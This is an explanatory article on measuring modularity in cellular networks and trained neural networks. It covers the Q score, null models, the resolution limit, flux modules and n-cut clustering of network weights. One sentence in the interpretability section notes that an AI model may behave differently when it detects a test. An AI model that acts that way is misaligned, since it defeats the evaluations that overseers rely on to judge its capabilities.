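# Measuring Modularity in Trained Neural Networks with Methods from Systems Biology

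## What counts as a module in a cell, and in a trained neural network?

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that work partly independently of one another. Biologists have long used the idea to describe organisms. Systems biologists, who study the genes, proteins and chemical reactions of a cell as whole networks, have developed measures of it, and researchers have since applied those measures to artificial neural networks. A module can mean a set of parts that interact more with one another than with the rest of the network, or a set of parts that together perform a separable function. These two definitions often identify the same parts, but much of the difficulty in the subject comes from cases where they differ.

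### Genes and chemical reactions as graphs

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. An edge can have a direction, a sign and a strength. The same information can be written as a square table, called the adjacency matrix, with a row and a column for each node and a non-zero entry for each edge. Measures of wiring are calculated from this table, so they depend on what researchers choose to count as a node and as an edge.

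In a gene regulatory network, the nodes are genes. Some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA near other genes and make the cell read those genes more or less often. Each such influence is an edge, positive for activation and negative for repression. Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019) studied a small example, the gap gene network of the fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*. Four of its genes, *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*, switch on in broad, overlapping bands along the embryo and help to fix where the body's segments will form. *Krüppel* and *giant* repress each other, so the graph has a negative edge in each direction between them.

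Bacterial networks are much larger. *Flexible gold standards for transcription factor regulatory interactions in Escherichia coli K-12* (Lara, Gama-Castro and colleagues, 2024) describes a recorded interaction in this gut bacterium as a transcription factor, its effect (positive or negative) and its target. *Complexity reduction by symmetry* began with about 4,690 *E. coli* genes from the database RegulonDB and kept 1,843, leaving out those with no clear regulatory role. It then merged many neighbouring genes into single nodes, because bacteria often transcribe a run of adjacent genes, called an operon, as one unit. This is sensible, but an operon is a tightly coordinated group, and merging it into one node removes it from any later search for modules.

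The edges in a metabolic network represent chemical relationships. Samal and Martin (2011) illustrate this in *Randomizing Genome-Scale Metabolic Networks* with three reactions from glycolysis, the pathway that breaks down sugar. One enzyme adds a phosphate group to glucose, another rearranges the product, and a third adds a second phosphate. A full drawing has nodes for both substances and reactions, with edges connecting each reaction to the substances it consumes or produces. A simpler drawing keeps only the substances and puts an arrow from glucose to glucose-6-phosphate because a reaction turns one into the other.

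Before making the simpler drawing, Samal and Martin delete the "currency" metabolites, such as ATP, which supplies the phosphate groups here and takes part in many other reactions. If ATP stayed in, it would link reactions that otherwise have little to do with each other. *Atmospheric Reaction Systems as Null-Models to Identify Structural Traces of Evolution* gives a common justification for the deletion, which is that very abundant substances do not limit the reactions that use them. *The topology of genome-scale metabolic reconstructions unravels independent modules* reports that leaving out the carriers of energy and electrons was critical to finding modules at all. It defends the deletion on the grounds that each reaction draws on a pool that the whole cell keeps at a steady level, and not on any one other reaction. This defence is reasonable, but the deletion makes metabolic modules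 depend partly on what the modeller removes.

### Neural networks as graphs

An artificial neural network also has nodes and weighted edges. Its nodes, the neurons, usually sit in layers. A neuron multiplies each value it receives from the previous layer by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero:

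a_j = σ(Σ_i w_ij a_i + b_j)

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j, w_ij is the weight of the connection from neuron i to neuron j, b_j is the constant, and σ is the nonlinear function. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function turns the network's errors into a single number. Gradient descent computes how that number would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Nobody assigns a job to any neuron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

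In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small networks to steer an agent around a four-by-four grid. The inputs are the positions of a goal and some obstacles relative to the agent, and the outputs are steps left, right, up and down. Each network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and there are 1,024 possible connections between those two layers alone.

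A neural network's graph differs from a cell's in ways that affect measurement. Experiments on cells miss some edges, whereas a researcher can read every weight in a neural network. But in an ordinary layered network, every neuron starts out connected to every neuron in the next layer, so only the size of an edge is informative, not its existence. The choice of node is also less obvious in a transformer, the design behind current language models. Its components read from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and add their results back to it. A node could be a neuron, a larger component, or a direction in the space of activations.

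Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes and why it behaves as it does, partly out of curiosity and partly for safety. Tests of a model's outputs can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot prove that the model lacks one, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Researchers can record and overwrite any activation. In ablation, they remove or overwrite part of the network to see what breaks, much as geneticists knock out a gene.

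Single neurons are awkward units for this work because many are polysemantic. They respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated, and changing their activation affects behaviour connected with each. Researchers therefore look for larger units, such as circuits. A circuit is the part of a network that suffices for a given behaviour. It is not necessarily a module, because it can share most of its parts with other circuits.

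### Biological senses of the word

*Modularity in Biological Networks* (Alcalá-Corona, Sandoval-Motta and colleagues, 2021) reports that biologists do not yet agree on what defines a module. The most widely accepted definition is a densely connected group, with many edges inside it and few to the outside. The standard score for it, Q, is the share of edges inside groups minus the share expected from random wiring. In protein interaction networks, for example, the products of genes linked to similar diseases bind to each other more often, forming clusters specific to a disorder.

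In another sense, a module is a set of genes whose activity rises and falls together, regardless of the wiring. In *The transcriptional regulatory network of the Escherichia coli MG1655 reference strain*, Bajpe, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured gene activity in 584 samples of one *E. coli* strain under many growth conditions. They then used a statistical method that separates mixed signals into independent components, and found 115 sets of genes that together explain 75% of the variance in gene activity. About two thirds of the sets match the targets of known regulators, which is good evidence that the method finds real structure. But 23 sets contain a single dominant gene and probably reflect noise, and only 1,385 of 4,305 genes belong to any set. Membership also changed when Bajpe and colleagues included data from altered strains.

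Evolutionary biologists often use "module" to mean a group of genes that affect the same traits but not other traits. In Darwin's finches, one signalling pathway influences beak length and a separate pathway influences beak depth. If a mutation changes only one pathway, natural selection can in principle adjust that dimension without changing the other.

A module can also be a part that keeps working when moved or isolated. Biochemists have rebuilt glycolysis and protein synthesis in test tubes from purified components. Other researchers have put the ion channels and pumps of nerve cells into cells that do not normally fire, and those cells produced electrical pulses. This is the most demanding of the four senses because it removes surroundings that might have contributed to the part's function, and few parts of a cell have passed such a test.

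### One system, different answers

Two body parts can be similar modules in one sense and different modules in another. Winther (2001), in *Varieties of Modules*, compares the eyes of insects and other arthropods with those of vertebrates. Winther counts them as similar developmental modules because both serve vision and similar regulatory genes guide their development. Their structures differ, since the arthropod eye is a compound eye and the vertebrate eye is a camera eye. They also work differently, since vertebrates change the size of the pupil and the shape of the lens, while arthropods use screening pigments and have a fixed focus.

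In Darwin's finches, beak length and depth develop through separate pathways in the embryo. Yet their genetic correlation is about 0.8 in the medium ground finch, compared with about 0.2 in the large cactus finch. Traits that develop separately can therefore still vary together in a population.

In the fly embryo, the functional grouping of segmentation genes matches the wiring between layers of the regulatory network, but not within the gap gene layer. Geneticists sorted the genes that control body segments into classes by the kind of damage each mutation caused. Jaeger and Monk (2021) recount in *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* that these classes later turned out to match the network's layers. Verd and colleagues report that the gap network is too small and too densely connected to split into clusters. Yet in a computer model fitted to measurements from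 embryos, they could remove one gene at particular positions with little effect on the pattern there: *knirps* towards the front of the trunk, *giant* in the middle and *hunchback* further back.

The three genes that remain at each position form a small subsystem. Towards the front, the boundaries between bands of gene activity stay fixed, while towards the rear they drift forward over time. The subsystems share genes, so dividing the graph into separate pieces cannot recover them. Verd and colleagues therefore define these modules by their behaviour over time rather than by their edges. They made the removals in the model rather than in living embryos, so the result depends on the model's accuracy, though earlier experiments had tested its mechanisms extensively.

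Biologists themselves complain about this. *Modularity in Development and Why It Matters to Evo-Devo* calls modularity easy to recognise but "difficult to define precisely". Zelditch and Goswami (2021), in *What does modularity mean?*, argue that the metrics also measure different properties, and that the methods for drawing module boundaries use criteria that sometimes conflict. A high score on one metric is therefore no evidence of a high score on another until someone has checked both on the same system.

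### Structural and functional modularity

Of these distinctions, research on neural networks mostly needs the one between structural and functional modularity. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections fall within groups rather than between them, and a researcher can compute it from the weights without running the network. Functional modularity is the degree to which different groups of parts do different jobs and can be disturbed separately, which a researcher can observe only by running the network.

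Some studies measure both in the same network. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes Q twice for a recurrent network, whose neurons feed back into one another, once from the weights and once from the correlations between the neurons' activities. The paper calls the second value functional modularity. Correlated activity is the counterpart of co-regulation among genes, but it does not establish that groups of neurons have separate functions, because two groups can be active at different moments and both be necessary for the same task.

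Double dissociation, a test from the study of brain damage, closes that gap. It requires that damage to one part impair one ability and spare a second, and that damage to another part do the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied the test to recurrent networks that had learned 11 simple cognitive tasks. They compared responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with judging which of two stimuli is stronger. Their score rises when damage selectively impairs one task and falls when it also impairs the other.

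Removing groups of neurons gave a score of 0.59 in networks that use softplus, a common nonlinear function, and 0.00 in networks that use tanh, another common one. By that standard, the tanh networks have no modules. Saha and colleagues then removed directions in activation space, each a weighted mixture of many neurons. The score for the tanh networks rose to 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles to one another and to 0.47 without that restriction.

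So the answer depends on what one counts as a part. The directions came from a search for the information each task needs, and such a search has far more freedom than a choice among existing neurons. But Saha and colleagues checked the result by ablation on data not used in the search, so it is not just a by-product of fitting.

A network can also be designed to have functional modules without structural ones. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) reports that a suitable loss function alone produced functional modularity in a network with connections between all its neurons. Physically separate groups did better still. The fully connected network had to develop strong inhibitory weights to cancel activity that never arises between separate groups. A structural measure that uses the size of weights but ignores their sign would count those inhibitory connections as links between groups, even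 though they keep the groups functionally separate.

### The appeal of modules to interpretability researchers

If a large network consisted of modules, a researcher could study one part at a time, then work out how the parts fit together. Soligo and colleagues argue for this approach. They say that explaining a network neuron by neuron scales badly because large networks have too many neurons and few of them mean anything alone, whereas modules might match the steps into which people divide a decision. They penalised long connections during training, and in their grid worlds the networks developed separate groups of neurons for movement along separate axes. But when the task was to reach the correct one of two keys, both groups still used the input that identified the correct key, even under the strongest penalty, so neither group can be fully understood without that input.

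These very small networks have an obvious division of labour to find, and they became modular because their training favoured modularity. They show that the approach can work, but not that large models trained in the ordinary way have parts of this kind.

The hope also assumes that a part behaves the same way inside the whole as it does when studied alone, which biologists have reason to distrust. Jaeger and Monk call this a "brittle assumption" that holds for machines designed to satisfy it. In gene networks, adding or removing a single connection can completely change what a small subnetwork can do. Getting from understanding to safety takes a further step, and Barez and colleagues describe the belief that mechanistic understanding directly makes systems safer as "largely untested".

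## How do biologists compute modularity from a wiring diagram?

Measuring structural modularity requires a score for any division of a network into groups and a way to find the division that scores best. Most biologists now use the score introduced in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (Newman and Girvan, 2004). Newman and Girvan needed a way to tell good divisions from bad because their algorithms always split a network into groups, even a completely random one.

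### The score Q

The share of edges inside groups would be a poor score by itself, because anyone can raise it to 1 by putting every node in the same group. That is why Q also subtracts the share expected from random wiring:

Q = Σ_s [ l_s/L − (d_s/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the modules s. L is the number of edges in the whole network, and l_s is the number with both ends in module s. The degree of a node is the number of edges attached to it, and d_s is the sum of the degrees of the module's nodes. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the module. The second is the share expected if the edges were connected at random. Cutting every edge in half would leave 2L loose ends, of which d_s belong to module s. If these ends were paired at random, each end of an edge would lie in the module with probability d_s/2L, so both would with probability (d_s/2L)².

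Take two triangles joined by a single edge. The network has seven edges, so L = 7. Each triangle contains three edges, so l_s = 3, and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, so d_s = 7. Treating each triangle as a module gives

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] ≈ 0.357

If the whole graph is one module, l_s is 7 and d_s is 14, so Q = 7/7 − (14/14)² = 0. Q is 0 for any network treated as a single module. Bad divisions can score below zero. For example, putting each of the six nodes in its own group gives Q = −0.17. Moving the node at one end of the bridge into the other triangle's group lowers Q from 0.357 to 0.12.

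Q cannot exceed 1. Newman and Girvan wrote that networks with strong group structure typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

An equivalent formula adds up A_ij − k_i k_j/2L for every pair of nodes in the same module and divides the total by 2L. A_ij is the entry for nodes i and j in the adjacency matrix, and k_i is the degree of node i. The formula also works for weighted edges, with A_ij as the weight of an edge and k_i as the sum of the weights at a node. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks: 15 years later* (Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte, 2023) points out that the formula tends to favor putting the best-connected nodes in different modules, because the expected number of edges it subtracts is large for pairs of high-degree nodes.

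### Searching for the best division

Researchers usually define a network's modularity as the highest Q of any division of its nodes. A computer can try all 203 divisions of a six-node network, but a 20-node network has more than 50 trillion. No known algorithm finds the maximum quickly for every large network, so researchers use methods that find a good division but don't guarantee that it is the best.

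The simplest is greedy merging. It starts with each node in its own group, joins the two groups whose union raises Q the most, and continues until no union helps. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, give the change in Q when groups i and j merge:

ΔQ = e_ij/L − 2(d_i/2L)(d_j/2L)

Here e_ij is the number of edges between the two groups. Merging the groups raises the score when e_ij exceeds d_i d_j/2L, the number expected from random wiring. For the two triangles that number is 49/14 = 3.5, and only one edge joins them, so merging lowers the score. The method's weakness is that it never undoes a merger that later turns out to be a mistake.

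*Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced the Louvain method, which lets nodes change groups. In the first phase, it moves each node in turn to the neighbouring group that gives the largest gain in modularity (Q), repeating until no single move raises Q. In the second phase, it shrinks each group to one node, adds up the edges between groups, and starts again on the smaller network. On a standard test network of 34 members of a karate club, the first round left six groups and the second left four, with Q = 0.42. A greedy method reached 0.38. On a map of part of the internet with 70,000 nodes, the Louvain method reached 0.781 in one second, while the greedy method reached 0.692 in 799 seconds.

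Simulated annealing is much slower, but biologists often use it on small networks because it can escape from a mediocre solution. It proposes random changes, such as moving a node or splitting a group, and accepts every change that raises Q. It also accepts some that lower Q, with probability e^(−|ΔQ|/T), where T is a "temperature". T falls during the search, so the search explores widely at first and accepts few losses later. For example, it accepts a loss of 0.01 about 37% of the time at T = 0.01, but only about once in 22,000 tries at T = 0.001.

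### Random networks also score well

The subtraction in Q corrects for chance in one fixed division, but not for searching many divisions for the highest Q. In a random graph, some nodes are slightly better connected to one another than average, and an algorithm that searches an enormous number of divisions will find groups of them. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, calculated the size of this effect when every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge. With 200 nodes and a 2% chance per pair, a random division into seven equal groups puts about 8 edges inside each group, while the best division typically puts about 36 there. Since the graph has roughly 400 edges, the best division has a Q of about 0.49, in the middle of Newman and Girvan's range for strong structure.

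In large random graphs, the attainable modularity score Q depends only on the average number of edges per node, and sparser graphs can score higher. A completely regular network can also score high. If 100 nodes form a ring and each is joined only to its two neighbours, cutting the ring into ten equal arcs gives Q = 0.8, even though the arcs could start at any node.

The problem is severe in metabolic networks, which are sparse. In *Hierarchical modularity of nested bow-ties in metabolic networks*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2006) calculated a modularity score of 0.85 for the metabolic network of *E. coli*. Sixty randomised copies of the network scored about 0.76, so they too are highly modular by the raw score.

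Zhao and colleagues made the copies by degree-preserving rewiring, the most common null model in this field. It picks two edges at random, A→B and C→D, and replaces them with A→D and C→B. It rejects the swap if one of the new edges already exists or if the network would become disconnected, and repeats this many times. Every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges, but larger patterns disappear. Suppose the triangles in the two-triangle graph are a, b, c and d, e, f, and the bridge joins c to d. Replacing a–b and e–f with a–e and b–f preserves every degree but destroys both triangles. The best division of the rewired graph scores 0.12, so the original graph's 0.357 is less impressive than it looks when compared with zero.

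Samal and Martin object that rewiring a metabolic network by swapping edges creates reactions that make no biochemical sense. A real network might then score as more modular than its null model simply because its reactions are chemically possible.

### Rescaling the score

Bigger networks tend to score higher, even with the same kind of structure. Good and colleagues show that the maximum Q approaches 1 as a typical network gains modules of the same kind. They mention a map of the web with 118 million nodes and a Q of at least 0.984. That score may mean only that the web is very large and not wired at random. They advise against comparing raw scores across networks.

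In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, who were comparing real networks with ones they had evolved on a computer, proposed a rescaled score:

Qm = (Qreal − Qrand)/(Qmax − Qrand)

Qreal is the best score found for the network, and Qrand is the average best score of its rewired copies. A network no more modular than its copies gets 0, and one that reaches Qmax gets 1.

Researchers have estimated Qmax in two ways. Kashtan and Alon used the highest Q that any network with the same degrees could reach. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) uses the simpler formula 1 − 1/M, where M is the number of modules in the real network. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) shows that this is the Q of a network with M equal modules and no edges between them. Each module holds 1/M of the edges, compared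 with an expected 1/M² under random wiring, and adding up the difference over all M modules gives 1 − 1/M. In the bacterial networks M ranged from 4 to 22, so Qmax ranged from 0.75 to about 0.95.

These ceilings can give quite different values of Qm. The two joined triangles score 0.357, the highest of any graph with the same degrees, so their Qm is 1 by the first method. By the second method, Qmax is 0.5, and Qm is 0.62 if Qrand is 0.12. The joined triangles cannot reach 0.5 because they need an edge between them. A published Qm is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which ceiling it is based on.

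Kashtan and Alon reported a Qm of 0.54 for the transcription network of *E. coli*, 0.54 for the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and 0.58 for a human signalling network. All three are a little over halfway from random to maximal. The raw scores that Fortunato and Barthélemy found differ much more, with Q = 0.75 for *E. coli* transcription and 0.40 for the worm's neurons. The two papers may not have used exactly the same data, but density explains much of the gap between these raw scores. The bacterial network was sparse, with 519 edges among 423 nodes, so its rewired copies would also score high. The worm's network was denser, with 2,345 edges among 306 nodes.

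Parter and colleagues needed the rescaling because the 117 bacterial species they compared had networks of different sizes. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* later used updated data to cast doubt on their conclusion about habitats, which is separate from the rescaling.

### Significant is not the same as strong

Some researchers report a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the real network's score exceeds the average score of its rewired copies. The z-score indicates how unlikely the structure is to arise by chance, but it doesn't measure how modular the network is.

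Alzoubi, Desouki and Lercher (2018), in *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy*, used computer models of metabolism in *E. coli* and baker's yeast. They disabled one gene at a time and recorded which of the cell's building materials the model could no longer make at the full rate. They then linked each gene to the materials, or traits, that it affected. The resulting graph had 50 traits for *E. coli* and 35 for yeast. Each edge records the effect of disabling a gene. The modularity measure identifies groups of edges, so a module is a set of genes that tend to affect the same traits.

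The scores were Q = 0.235 for *E. coli* and 0.197 for yeast, both below the range Newman and Girvan gave. None of 10,000 rewired copies of either graph scored as high, and the real scores were 9.1 and 4.9 standard deviations above the copies' mean, respectively. The nodes' degrees alone almost certainly don't explain the modules, but many edges still run between them.

Alzoubi and colleagues call the modularity low, comparing their z-scores with a median of 37 in five other sets of gene–trait data, which came from experiments rather than metabolic models. The comparison is suggestive at best, because z-scores are a poor way to compare the strength of modularity across different networks. Chance fluctuations tend to average out in larger networks, so the standard deviation shrinks and the same difference in Q gives a bigger z-score. The *E. coli* metabolic network of Zhao and colleagues scored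 only 0.09 higher than its copies, but that difference was about 22 standard deviations. However, the copies already scored 0.76 and no network can exceed 1, so 0.09 was more than a third of the largest possible increase.

### Merged modules and near-ties

Maximising Q can also hide obvious modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy took 30 groups of five nodes, with every node joined to all others in its group, and linked the groups in a ring by single edges. Treating each group as a module gives a Q of 0.876, but combining neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.888. Merging two groups raises Q when there are more edges between them than random wiring would be expected to produce. Each group has a total degree of 22 and the network has 330 edges, so the expected number between two given groups is 22²/660 ≈ 0.73, and the single real edge exceeds this. With only 20 groups in the ring, the expected number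 is 1.1, so merging neighbours would lower Q. Whether two groups count as one module therefore depends on the number of edges in the whole network, including edges that connect to neither group.

Maximizing modularity can miss small modules, a problem called the resolution limit. Fortunato and Barthélemy calculated that in a network with L edges, two linked modules with fewer than about √(L/2) internal edges each will merge even if only one edge connects them. Larger modules can merge too if they share more edges. When the two researchers searched inside the modules of real networks, they found many smaller ones. The 27 modules of the *E. coli* transcription network became 76, yeast's 9 became 57, and the worm's 4 became 15. Searching inside a module ignores its edges to the rest of the network, but they checked that each smaller group still had more internal edges than random wiring would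 give it.

Multiplying the random term in Q by an adjustable factor changes the size of the groups found by maximizing Q. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) reports that a low setting merges small groups and a high setting splits large ones. In its test networks with groups of very different sizes, no setting recovered the true groups, although other methods found them easily.

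Good and colleagues found that the resolution limit doesn't apply to some networks with weighted edges. If each group spreads its outside connections thinly over all the others, the connections between any two groups weaken as the network grows, in line with the random term. This could help with neural networks, whose layers are densely connected, but Good and colleagues also warn that dense networks have more near-ties, where different groupings score almost equally well.

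Suppose a network has 20 equally dense modules with few edges between them. Merging two of them lowers Q by at most 0.005. There are at least 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, ways to combine neighbouring modules, and many of them score almost as well as the best division. The number of combinations grows at least exponentially with the number of modules, so the correct division becomes harder to identify as a network becomes more modular.

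Divisions with nearly equal scores can differ greatly. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring divisions of the 482-node metabolic network of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis, and found that they disagreed mostly about the largest modules. When they kept the nine largest modules of each division and merged the rest, the average difference between divisions fell by only 0.05%. Nearly half of the difference came from the two largest modules.

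Getting similar answers from repeated runs of a fast search doesn't show that other divisions would score much worse. On this network, the Louvain method's divisions varied only about half as much in average module density as those from simulated annealing, because the method samples a narrower set of solutions. Since many different divisions have nearly the same high score, a high score is easy to find, and an estimate of Q is more reliable than a list of which nodes belong to which module. To produce such a list, Good and colleagues suggest combining many high-scoring divisions.

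### Choices made before any score

All these calculations start from a finished graph. Building one for metabolism takes several decisions, beginning with how to remove currency metabolites such as ATP and water. Parter and colleagues removed them from the whole network. Zhao and colleagues decided reaction by reaction which connections to remove. For example, 2-oxoglutarate and glutamate merely carry amino groups in many reactions, so their connections there can be removed. But in one reaction the cell makes glutamate from 2-oxoglutarate and ammonia, so that connection has to stay. This is more careful than deleting a substance everywhere, but someone has to judge thousands of reactions.

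The gene–trait study shows that removing ATP from the graph can hide a route by which damage spreads. When Alzoubi and colleagues gave their yeast model unlimited ATP, more than half of the genes that had affected several building materials affected fewer of them. The original effects had therefore spread at least partly through the supply of ATP. A graph without ATP records reasonably well which substances turn into which, but it is a poor guide to how far damage spreads, and it will make a cell look more modular than a knockout experiment would.

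Biologists must also choose whether to keep the direction of edges. Zhao and colleagues kept it, drawing reversible reactions as two-way edges, while Parter and colleagues ignored it. Newman and Girvan had argued that direction often matters little for finding groups. In a food web, for example, the aim is to learn which species interact, regardless of which eats the other. This argument is less convincing for metabolism, where a change in supply can pass through an irreversible reaction in only one direction. Parter and colleagues list ignoring direction as a limitation of their study, along with the fact that only some reactions run in any one environment.

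It is also unclear what should count as an edge. The reaction that makes glutamate from glutamine and 2-oxoglutarate becomes two arrows, one from each starting material. These look like two independent routes, although the reaction needs both substances at once. *On Functional Module Detection in Metabolic Networks* (Koch and Ackermann, 2013) describes graphs that avoid this problem. A hypergraph allows one edge to join any number of substances, and a bipartite graph keeps the reactions as nodes, as in Samal and Martin's fuller drawing of glycolysis. Parter and colleagues repeated their analysis on bipartite graphs and got similar results, so at least their comparison between species did not depend on this choice.

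Their main analysis used only the largest connected piece of each network, to avoid bias from small isolated pieces. An isolated piece has no outside edges, so it counts as a module under Q whatever it contains. They also analysed the entire networks and got similar results.

### Modules defined by flow

A wiring diagram shows which substances are connected but leaves out the proportions in which reactions use and make them, so Q doesn't take those proportions into account. Koch and Ackermann give an example from a simplified model of potato metabolism, in which one step turns 29 molecules of ADP into ATP for each molecule of a sugar phosphate.

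Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011), in *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, instead define modules by the proportions between reaction rates, or fluxes. They assume a steady state, in which the cell makes each internal substance exactly as fast as it uses it up. Two reactions belong to the same module if the ratio of their fluxes is the same in every possible steady state.

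Suppose one reaction turns A into B, another turns B into C, and nothing else makes or uses B. The two must run at the same rate, or B would accumulate or run out, so they form a module. If a third reaction also uses B, the first two can run at different rates and no longer form a module. Modules can have more complicated shapes. One in *E. coli* has a branch and a cycle, and contains 12 reactions that help build the cell envelope.

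Linear optimisation can find these modules efficiently. The definition determines them without a search for the highest score, so there is no resolution limit and there are no near-ties between alternative divisions. The modules never overlap, and a reaction whose flux is not tied to any other reaction's belongs to no module. The model can also keep ATP, because it includes the amounts that each reaction uses.

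Samal and colleagues found 100 such modules in *E. coli*. In 50 of them, every reaction belonged to the same textbook pathway, a much closer match than chance would give. Most of the modules that Zhao and colleagues found from the wiring diagram contained parts of several pathways, and some central pathways were spread over several modules. But part of the agreement between flux modules and textbook pathways follows from how the modules are defined, because the simplest flux module is an unbranched chain of reactions, which textbooks also tend to draw as a pathway.

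This approach also allows a better null model than rewiring. Samal and colleagues sampled random sets of known reactions and kept only those that could produce everything a cell needs to grow. These random networks contain no chemically impossible reactions, and the *E. coli* network was still significantly more modular than them.

The main limitation is that a model of this kind needs the proportions of reactants and products in every reaction in the cell. In 2007, Parter and colleagues could find sufficiently complete models for only a handful of species. The definition is also strict, since one newly discovered reaction can break up a module. It also depends on the conservation of matter. Signals in a gene regulatory network or an artificial neural network do not have to balance in this way, so researchers have to look for modules there in the wiring or in the effects of interventions.

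## Are the weights of trained neural networks more clustered than chance?

The weights of trained neural networks are usually slightly more clustered than chance, but the result depends on the type of network, the training method and the random networks used for comparison. Much of the evidence comes from two studies of image classifiers, by Daniel Filan and colleagues in 2020 and 2021. Researchers have since applied similar methods to transformers.

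### From weights to clusters

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats each trained network as an undirected graph. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the ordinary kind of layered network, every neuron, including the input pixels and the outputs, is a node. The strength of the edge between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight that connects them.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, often 3-by-3, over an image. In the network's graph, each node is a channel, which is a set of neurons that apply the same grids at different positions. One grid connects each pair of channels in neighbouring layers, and the edge's weight is the sum of the absolute values in that grid.

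The score is the normalised cut, or n-cut. For a division of the nodes into k groups X_1 to X_k, it is

n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, X̄_i)/vol(X_i)

Here W(X_i, X̄_i) is the total weight of the edges leaving group i, and vol(X_i) is the sum of the degrees of its nodes, where a node's degree is the total weight of its edges. Each term is the fraction of a group's volume that comes from edges leaving the group, so n-cut divided by k is the average of this fraction across groups. Lower values mean better-separated clusters. In the two joined triangles of the previous section, each triangle has a volume of 7 and one outgoing edge, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.29.

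The n-cut is closely related to the modularity score Q. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) summarises a proof that minimising the n-cut is equivalent to maximising a version of Q in which each module's contribution is divided by the module's total degree. If all k groups have the same volume, Q = 1 − (1 + n-cut)/k, which gives 0.357 for the triangles, as before. Researchers choose the number of groups before they compute an n-cut, whereas a search for the highest Q also determines that number.

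No known algorithm finds the lowest n-cut quickly, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation, spectral clustering. It starts from the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where A is the adjacency matrix and D has the nodes' degrees on its diagonal. The k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues give every node k coordinates, and strongly connected nodes tend to get similar coordinates. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups nodes whose coordinates are close.

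Soligo and colleagues tried the Louvain method on layered networks and found that its groups covered too few layers and did not follow the direction of processing. They attribute this to the large number of connections from each input and to the lack of connections between non-neighbouring layers.

### What the graph leaves out

Taking absolute values removes the distinction between excitatory and inhibitory connections. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) keeps it by computing a directed Q for the positive weights and subtracting the directed Q for the negative weights. Inhibition inside a group therefore lowers the score, which makes sense if groups compete by inhibiting each other but penalizes modules that rely on internal inhibition.

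The graph also omits the constants added at each neuron and the nonlinear function. A large negative constant can keep a neuron at zero for every input, but the graph still includes the neuron's edges. The graph leaves out the input data too. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so their weights never affect the output, but the graph treats them like any other weights.

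Weights show which parts of a network can influence each other, but they are a poor guide to which parts are active together. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined this in attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. For each pair of heads, it compared the strength of their connection in the weights with the correlation of their activity on a large sample of text. Across whole models, the two measures were almost unrelated, with correlations of −0.03 in GPT-2 Small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation was higher in some layers, reaching 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia.

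### Small networks and their shuffled copies

The first of the two studies, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), tested MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Filan and colleagues trained each network for 20 passes through the training images, then continued training while pruning (setting the smallest weights to zero) until 90% of the weights were zero. They trained ten networks on each of three image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles, here in greyscale).

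For each network, they made 320 copies by randomly shuffling the entries of every layer's weight matrix. They then used an algorithm to divide the network and each copy into four clusters. Because the algorithm searches for clusters afresh in each copy, the comparison accounts for the structure that any search will find by chance. They also trained ten networks per collection with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training.

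| Images | Dropout | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

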